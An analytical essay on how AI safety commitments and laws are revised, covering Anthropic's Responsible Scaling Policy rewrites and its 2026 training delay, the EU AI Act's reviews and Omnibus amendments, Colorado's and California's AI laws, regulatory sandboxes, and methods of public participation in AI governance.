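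The company could solve this by making the promise expensive to break, for example with a contract that costs it 7 if it fails to pause. It should be wary of a promise that nobody can break. Suppose there is a probability q that a pause would cost 30 instead of 6, perhaps because a reckless rival would take the lead. An unbreakable promise is then worth

10 − 6(1 − q) − 30q = 4 − 24q

so the company should not make it if q is above one in six. With the contract, the company pauses in the ordinary case and pays 7 to escape in the bad one. The promise is then worth 4 − q, which is always positive, provided people still trust a promise with this exit. Breaking a promise should therefore cost more than the ordinary temptation to break it, but less than the damage from keeping a bad one.

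When a company rewrites a voluntary safety policy, the main penalty is damage to its reputation. The company also decides for itself whether its situation is ordinary or bad.

### The original design

Anthropic (2026) describes the first RSP as a set of if-then commitments, or promises to adopt a particular safeguard if a system reaches a particular capability. For example, if a model had enough biological knowledge to help people create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. These commitments were a way around the evidence dilemma because the company did not have to put safeguards in place before they were needed, but still chose them before it had a finished product to defend.

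Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it understood stronger models better. This was reasonable under deep uncertainty, but it made the promises about the most dangerous models the least specific. Waiting also lets a company define safeguards after it knows which ones it can realistically implement.

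The policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, that the original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. It then required Anthropic to press the American government to act.

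The if-then design worked at the level that Anthropic had defined well. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so.

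### Eight revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these changes among others:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
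| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A complete rewrite, without the pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over external reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
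| 3.4 | July 2026 | Full risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; a duty to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, but twice Anthropic relaxed a requirement that it had just missed or was about to face. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had made its teams run tests often when they should have been improving them. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it. It argued that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting past a model's protections, and that few employees could steal a model.

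Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had missed a deadline. However, a company looking for an excuse would have made the same changes at the same times, so outsiders can judge the changes only by the quality of Anthropic's reasons.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry. The company also no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptably low.

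Two new documents partly replace the pause. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress toward them.

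Anthropic gave four reasons for the rewrite:

- Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high.
- Better studies took too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
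- Governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act.
- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have had to pause for years, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think their decisions were unreasonable. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, because people work towards them rather than argue about whether the goals apply.

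The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required subjective assessments. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure is convincing, but if a heavy penalty biases the people who do the measuring, that is as good a reason to have someone else measure as it is to reduce the penalty. Anthropic mostly reduced the penalty. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the highest AI research threshold and leaves out important information.

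### For and against

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. But they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a report will attract less attention than breaking a promise. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have made further promises without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap or a board vote on very capable models.

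However, they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger from other companies' models.

They also describe a change of default that may matter more than the lost pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In those cases, the new default leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one would have.

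Anthropic had a good reason to change the thresholds in the rewrite, because it had learned that it could not tell clearly from its tests when a model became dangerous. The inaction of governments and the behaviour of rivals are different, because they affect how hard the promise is to keep and not the danger it was meant to prevent.

The answer to the second question is mostly no, because Anthropic had always said it would update the policy but had set no date or evidence for reconsidering the pause. The escape clause came closest to a planned exit, and Anthropic rewrote the policy without using it. Karnofsky feared that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would show other companies that they could drop inconvenient promises of this kind. But to invoke it, Anthropic would have had to say that a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and outsiders could have challenged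 that claim. Anthropic therefore removed the pause ad hoc, and its evidence supported this change less well than the others.

### A threshold met and a delay

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. At that rate, developers would make two years' progress in one. If more hardware and better methods normally multiply their effective computing power by 9 in a year, it would instead be multiplied by 9², or 81.

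In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A trigger that takes expectations into account is useful when change is this fast, because the company can act without waiting for proof.

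Under the current policy, crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Anthropic must pursue its Roadmap goals and may have to commission an outside review. It must delay development only in special cases, such as when it clearly leads its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the old policy, crossing a very similar threshold would have required safeguards above ASL-3, or a pause, unless the escape clause applied.

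On 18 November critics of Anthropic, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, issued a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the decision to drop the pause. But the old promise was always conditional, though Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic let people think otherwise. The accusation of racing is harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that a leading company can induce others to copy its safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the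 field.

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

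The AI Futures Project modelled the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it, because it applies to every new frontier model. The project estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

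In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates share its assumptions. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates his company's measures would delay superintelligence by a few weeks.

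Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The staff transfers may also improve safety in ways the length of the delay doesn't measure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no company can do so. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

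The delay made Anthropic's practice stricter, though nothing in the policy required it. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, and there is no published standard for that decision. As Karnofsky's case for flexibility implies, a company that has given up its promise to pause may still choose to pause, but nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on this delay.

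### Making promises harder to weaken

Several devices can raise the price of a convenient retreat without ruling out a justified change.

The least burdensome check on changes to a company's safety policy is to publish the reasons for them. Anthropic keeps a changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. A Californian law, SB 53, requires every large developer of frontier models to publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days. Publishing reasons hardly delays good changes, but it cannot stop bad ones, and critics see the reasons only once the decision is final.

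Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect, so it can give no advance notice. A sixty-day notice period would give employees, customers and officials time to object before a change takes effect. A company sometimes needs to act quickly, but mainly when it is making a rule stricter, and those changes could be exempt.

Requiring outside approval is a stronger check because outsiders can block a change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can veto the choice of external reviewers but not changes to the policy. A veto over the policy would make it much harder for the company to weaken its promises for convenience. It would also give great power to a few trustees, who might misjudge a technical question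 or come to share the company's outlook.

A company can also make its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a Roadmap goal simply because the company failed to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one early goal in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. This supports Karnofsky's belief in achievable goals, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

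OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets firmer conditions for changing safeguards in response to competition. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but first it must confirm that the risks have really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make a retreat harder to disguise, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

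A sensible combination would let a company tighten its policy at once but require 60 days' notice, published reasons and an independent body's approval to loosen it. In an emergency, the company could suspend a rule immediately, but the suspension would lapse after 90 days unless the independent body confirmed it. This would have burdened Anthropic little in February 2026, since Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for a year.

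## Laws with built-in review

A company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes. A law can bind officials more tightly by setting the date of a review, the evidence they must consider and which details of the law they may change themselves. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has an elaborate system of such rules. But the largest changes to the Act so far came through a new law, and legislators agreed on them before the first annual review appeared.

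### The legal tools

Legislators have five main tools for keeping a law up to date. They differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials must assess a rule by a set date | The rule stays as it is |
| Expiry date, or "sunset clause" | A rule ends on a set date unless legislators renew it | The rule ends |
| Delegated power | Legislators let an executive body change specified details | The details stay as they are |
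| Technical standards | The law sets a general goal, and experts in standards bodies write the details | Firms have to work out for themselves how to comply |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises trials of new products under adjusted rules | The trial ends and the ordinary rules apply |

An expiry date puts the most pressure on legislators, but it does not ensure that they will have any evidence by that date. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, exempted those already in circulation, and asked for a study of the effects. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper reported that it was too early to judge the effect on gun crime because so many older magazines were still in use. The ban expired that September.

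Temporary rules can also become permanent. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. Expiry dates are a poor fit for some rules, because a firm may put off spending on compliance with a rule that might soon lapse.

### What the Commission may change alone

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, such as using AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful behaviour. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Firms may sell AI systems for these uses only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

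Under Article 7, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III by itself if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided this does not lower the overall level of protection. But it cannot prohibit a practice or create a ninth area. Those changes require new legislation from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

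Article 97 controls how the Commission uses this power. Each change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Either can also revoke the power at any time. The power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, whereas a power with an ordinary expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it.

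The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of that part of the Act, sets out the timetable for reviews. The Commission must assess both lists every year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether Annex III needs new areas. By August 2029 it must evaluate the whole Act. Formally, this is planned adaptation, though the Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary".

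AI companions show the limits of the quick procedure. Suppose researchers established in 2027 that companions damage teenagers' friendships. None of the eight areas covers friendship, so the Commission probably could not classify companions as high-risk by itself, except for those that recognize users' emotions, which the Act already covers. For other companions, it would have to propose a new area. The quick procedure therefore works better for variations on harms that legislators had in mind when they wrote the Act than for harms they did not foresee.

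There is a good democratic reason for this limit, because adding a new area would impose heavy duties on a whole industry, and elected legislators should arguably make that decision. EU treaties also allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. New legislation need not be very slow. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but the 2026 law amending it took less than eight months.

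### The first annual review

The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted national governments and held a public consultation in June and July 2025 that drew 547 responses. They also sorted 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitoring database, collected mostly from news reports between January 2024 and May 2025.

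Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 30%, or some 1,140, deserved closer examination. Officials found one clear gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The existing prohibitions covered AI that manipulates or exploits people into harmful behaviour, so they did not apply to fake nudes, whose victims are not manipulated into doing anything.

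The Commission judged most other changes premature and wanted to see how the existing rules worked before adding more. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk rules had not begun to apply. The Commission marked AI companions and self-help chatbots for monitoring, along with addictive design, AI used in debt collection and several other systems. It reasoned that the law on medical devices covers self-help chatbots that meet its definition of a device, and that the Act's prohibitions might cover the most harmful of the rest.

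Lack of experience with the rules is a good reason not to judge whether they work, but a weaker reason for leaving a system off the list, because AI companions could harm friendship whether or not a European law has begun to apply. National governments had a better argument for waiting. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on classification, so nobody could be sure what the list already covered.

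The Commission also relied on incident databases, which miss gradual harms such as pupils slowly learning less because they depend on an AI tutor. Officials decided against classifying most AI systems for independent learning as high-risk, partly because they had found no incidents involving them. The Commission acknowledged that the databases were incomplete but did not order a panel survey or any other study that could have detected gradual effects.

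In the consultation, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions and about 20% wanted changes such as new high-risk uses. Officials counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the results don't measure how many people actually were.

The review was also slow. The consultation closed in July 2025, and the report appeared ten months later, after Parliament and the Council had agreed to close the gap it identified.

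### The Omnibus

The Commission had proposed amending the Act in November 2025, in a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made these changes among others:

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
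| National sandboxes | Ready by August 2026 | Ready by August 2027 |
| Systems that create sexual deepfakes without consent | Not prohibited | Prohibited from December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support it |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

The legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and national authorities were late. The Act's requirements are general, so firms need standards to know, for example, how to test whether a system is accurate enough. Independent evidence also shows that preparations were behind schedule. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that only eight of the 27 member states had a listed contact point by March 2026, and that none had reported a finished sandbox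 by April. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the classification guidelines and further standards were still not final in July.

Others suspect that the missing standards were an excuse for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. In Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned European leaders against excessive regulation of AI. Stand-alone systems got a 16-month delay, not far short of what the companies wanted.

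The rest of the Omnibus helps to separate these explanations. Missing standards cannot explain why legislators weakened the duty on staff knowledge, or why they moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machinery. The Omnibus justifies the first of these changes by the experience of firms, particularly small ones. That is learning of a kind, but it is learning about the burden of a rule from the people who bear it. (What delay costs firms and the public is a separate question.)

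Pressure from industry probably does not explain everything, however, because legislators also made the Act stricter in places. They restored a duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and gave the Commission's AI Office stronger enforcement powers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. Most plausibly, late standards made some delay necessary, while pressure from companies made it easier to grant a long one and to loosen other rules at the same time. Nothing in the Omnibus suggests that legislators postponed the duties because they had learned that high-risk systems were less dangerous than expected.

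The Commission originally proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. Legislators kept only the December 2027 date. A fixed date lets firms plan and prevents the Commission from choosing when the duties begin, but it also means they cannot begin early if the standards arrive early. Legislators also repeated the original mistake of fixing a start date without any guarantee that the standards will be ready, although the Omnibus tells the Commission to have them in place in time.

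The delay will also weaken later reviews. The Omnibus postponed the duties but did not change the review dates in Article 112. The review of Annex III's areas is still due by August 2028, only eight months after the duties for stand-alone systems begin and in the same month as those for regulated products. In its first review, the Commission thought it would need at least a year's experience of the prohibitions to evaluate them properly. By that standard, the 2028 review will be premature too. Legislators could have avoided this by scheduling each review for a fixed period after the relevant duties began.

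### Where the deepfake ban came from

The ban on sexual deepfake systems is the change that most clearly came from learning about harm. The Omnibus mentions the duty to keep the prohibitions under review and cites the spread of "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. But the annual review did not produce the ban. Several respondents had raised the problem by July 2025, but the Commission's proposal that November omitted a ban. Parliament and the Council added one and agreed on it on 7 May 2026, thirteen days before the review appeared.

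The problem had become hard to ignore in January, when users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. In Parliament, Michael McNamara, who was responsible for steering the Omnibus, led the push for a ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

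The ban was therefore an ad hoc revision, but it was well founded because the harm was serious and easy to trace, and the Commission's own analysis identified the same gap. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as those that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. It took effect on 2 December. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but repeating the count a year later would be a useful measure.

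Legislators can respond to a scandal without a review clause, so scheduled reviews are needed for harms that never cause a scandal, such as a gradual loss of friends. The first review had gathered almost no evidence about such harms.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The original law covered AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. It required companies to carry out impact assessments and take care to prevent the systems from discriminating.

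Governor Jared Polis asked for revisions to Colorado's AI law as soon as it passed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes how legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it. In the meantime, they moved its start from February to June 2026. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect in January 2027.

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's part in it and how the person can correct wrong information or ask a human to reconsider. The new law is broader in some respects, since it covers tools that "materially influence"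 a decision even when a person makes it, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

Supporters of the rewrite can say it came from careful study. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Robert Rodriguez, one of the new law's sponsors, told CBS News (2026) that the old law was "pretty aggressive".

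There is at least as much evidence that Colorado replaced its AI law under pressure. Businesses had criticized the law heavily, and the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The replacement leaves out a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Governor Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

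No company had ever had to obey the old law, so legislators could learn only what people expected it to do, not whether it reduced discrimination or how much it cost. The rewrite was also ad hoc, because the governor's request for revisions did not specify any evidence to gather.

The new law may also produce less evidence than the old one would have. Suppose a lender's system approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each rejected applicant might receive a plausible explanation and be unable to see the pattern. An impact assessment that compared the two groups could reveal it. Colorado's attorney general has to write detailed rules before January, and could use them to require companies to keep records that allow such comparisons, if the law gives him enough authority. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that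 only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot uncover such evidence by suing under it.

### California's yearly recommendation

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

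SB 53 relies mainly on a yearly recommendation to keep pace with AI. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Only the legislature can change them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, but legislators removed that power.

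The definition could become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would then take

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in 2027, and its developer could fall outside the law. A department that noticed this could recommend a lower threshold, but nothing would happen unless legislators found time to pass a bill. The EU's arrangement is different. The AI Act has a computing threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can change it by a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. So inaction by legislators blocks an update in California and lets one through in the EU.

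Under California's arrangement, an official cannot extend the law to new companies without a legislative vote. As a compromise, the department's recommendation could take effect after six months unless the legislature rejected it. Even then, the yearly review would cover only who must obey the law, not whether the law works. SB 53's central duties also concern catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the review would not lead officials to look for slow social effects.

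### What regulators learn from sandboxes

The Commission expects the AI Act's sandboxes to reveal gaps in the rules. Most of the evidence on whether sandboxes can do this comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016.

In the best study, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared firms that had entered the British sandbox with firms that had not. They found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% and its chance of raising any capital by about half. They suggest that the sandbox reassured investors and made the rules less uncertain for firms. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money, but the study did not measure whether customers were safer or whether regulators wrote better rules.

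The regulator's own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) also relied largely on business results. The regulator had accepted 50 of the first 146 applications, and 41 of those firms ran tests. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch. That figure might be high because the products were sound, because the regulator had picked promising firms, or because the trials were too small to reveal problems.

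Small trials are a real limitation. If a product seriously harms one customer in a thousand and 300 people try it, the chance that nobody in the trial comes to harm is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about three trials in four would find nothing wrong.

Some regulators have learned from sandboxes, though this learning has been measured less often. Malaysia's central bank let money-transfer firms test ways of checking customers' identities remotely, and later issued rules that allowed such checks more widely. A sandbox suited this question because officials could soon see whether the checks worked. But nobody knows whether the bank would have written the same rules without the trials. The legal scholars Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche and colleagues argue in *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020) that much of the benefit attributed to sandboxes comes from regulators talking to firms, which they can do through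 an advice office without running trials.

A regulator could use a sandbox to test whether an AI companion's age check keeps children out or whether its filter catches messages about suicide. To learn about its own rules as well as the product, the regulator would have to decide before each trial which rule was in doubt and what result would change it. It would also have to publish the results when a product failed, though the firm might prefer to keep them quiet.

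## Continuing input from the people affected

Regulators who run a sandbox learn mostly from the firms in it. The people who will live with an AI product know other things, but someone usually has to ask them. There are three common reasons for asking, and each requires different participants and methods.

The people affected may know something the designers don't, as the fifteen-year-old does about her friends' evenings. Organizers who want this knowledge should look for people with unusual experience rather than a cross-section of the public. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of strong attachment to ChatGPT, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of them. Organizers would have to seek out these users, along with their parents and doctors, to learn what such attachment is like.

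People may also have a right to a say in the rules they live under, even if their input adds no new information. If so, everyone affected needs an equal chance of being heard, including people who never use the product, and officials have to give their views some weight in the decision. Officials who consulted a random sample and then ignored it would not respect this right, even if they learned something.

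Finally, organizers may hope that people will accept a decision more readily if they took part in it. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that AI governance without public involvement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. On this view, the most important participants are those who could resist, which may include the companies that have to obey the rule. It also matters who organizes the process. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne, reports a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in which 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. Acceptance is also the easiest of the three aims to abuse, because organizers can sometimes win it without changing anything.

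### Diversity and ability

Supporters of public participation often cite a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In it, a group works on a problem with many possible solutions, each with a score that everyone agrees on. One member improves a solution until she gets stuck, and the next member takes over from there. The group stops when no member can improve the result.

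Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that every inferior solution can be improved by someone in the population, and that one type of solver is better on average than any other. They then show that a large enough group chosen at random will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a large enough pool.

For example, suppose there are four designs for a time limit on an AI companion, with scores from 1 to 4. An engineer can turn designs 1 and 2 into design 4 but sees nothing wrong with design 3. A teenager can do nothing with designs 1 and 2 but knows how her friends would get around design 3, and can turn it into design 4. If each design is equally likely to be the starting point, their average results are

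engineer: (4 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.75

teenager: (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.75

A second engineer who thinks like the first adds nothing, but the engineer and the teenager together always reach 4. The proof depends on the same effect, because as the pool grows it contains more solvers who think exactly like the best one, until the "best" group contains only copies of that solver.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the original statement of Hong and Page's theorem and argued that the corrected version is close to trivial. Hong and Page assume that someone can always improve an inferior solution, and they compare the random group with a team of clones, so the conclusion follows almost at once. Thompson also argued that their computer simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

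Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that randomly chosen citizens would outperform a real panel of experts, who are not copies of one another. This weakens the case that the political theorist Hélène Landemore built partly on the theorem in *Democratic Reason* (2013), where she argued that large, inclusive groups tend to make better decisions. The example still supports the more modest point that similar people get stuck in the same places, but even that requires everyone to agree on the scores. If a parent thinks design 2 is better than design 3 and a teenager thinks the opposite, they may undo each other's work indefinitely. The theorem therefore gives some support for asking people what they know, but it does not support the claim that they have a right to a say.

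### Five methods

| Method | Steps | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Officials publish questions or a draft, anyone may answer by a deadline, and officials summarize the answers and revise the draft | Usually once per decision |
| Citizens' assembly | Organizers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, experts brief them, and they discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations | Usually once |
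| Online opinion mapping | Participants vote on short statements and add their own, and software finds groups who vote alike and statements that every group supports | Once, but cheap to repeat |
| Standing panel | Members meet regularly, officials answer their recommendations, and new members replace some of the old ones at intervals | Continuing |
| Complaint channel | Anyone reports a problem, and a named office records it, investigates, replies and looks for patterns | Continuing |

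A consultation attracts people who have time and a strong interest in the outcome. That is acceptable when officials want knowledge, but the number of responses on each side is little guide to what the public thinks. Opinion polls reach a more representative group, though Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that they indicate only broadly how people might judge a particular proposal.

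Assemblies give people time to learn about a subject before they give their views. EPFL's assembly had 40 randomly chosen members, who produced 20 proposals in four days. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes a longer one in early 2026, in which 105 people from around the world were to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions. But assemblies are small enough that they can miss some of the people affected. If 1% of the population depends heavily on AI companions, the chance that a random group of 40 includes nobody who does is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Organizers could invite some people who do as witnesses.

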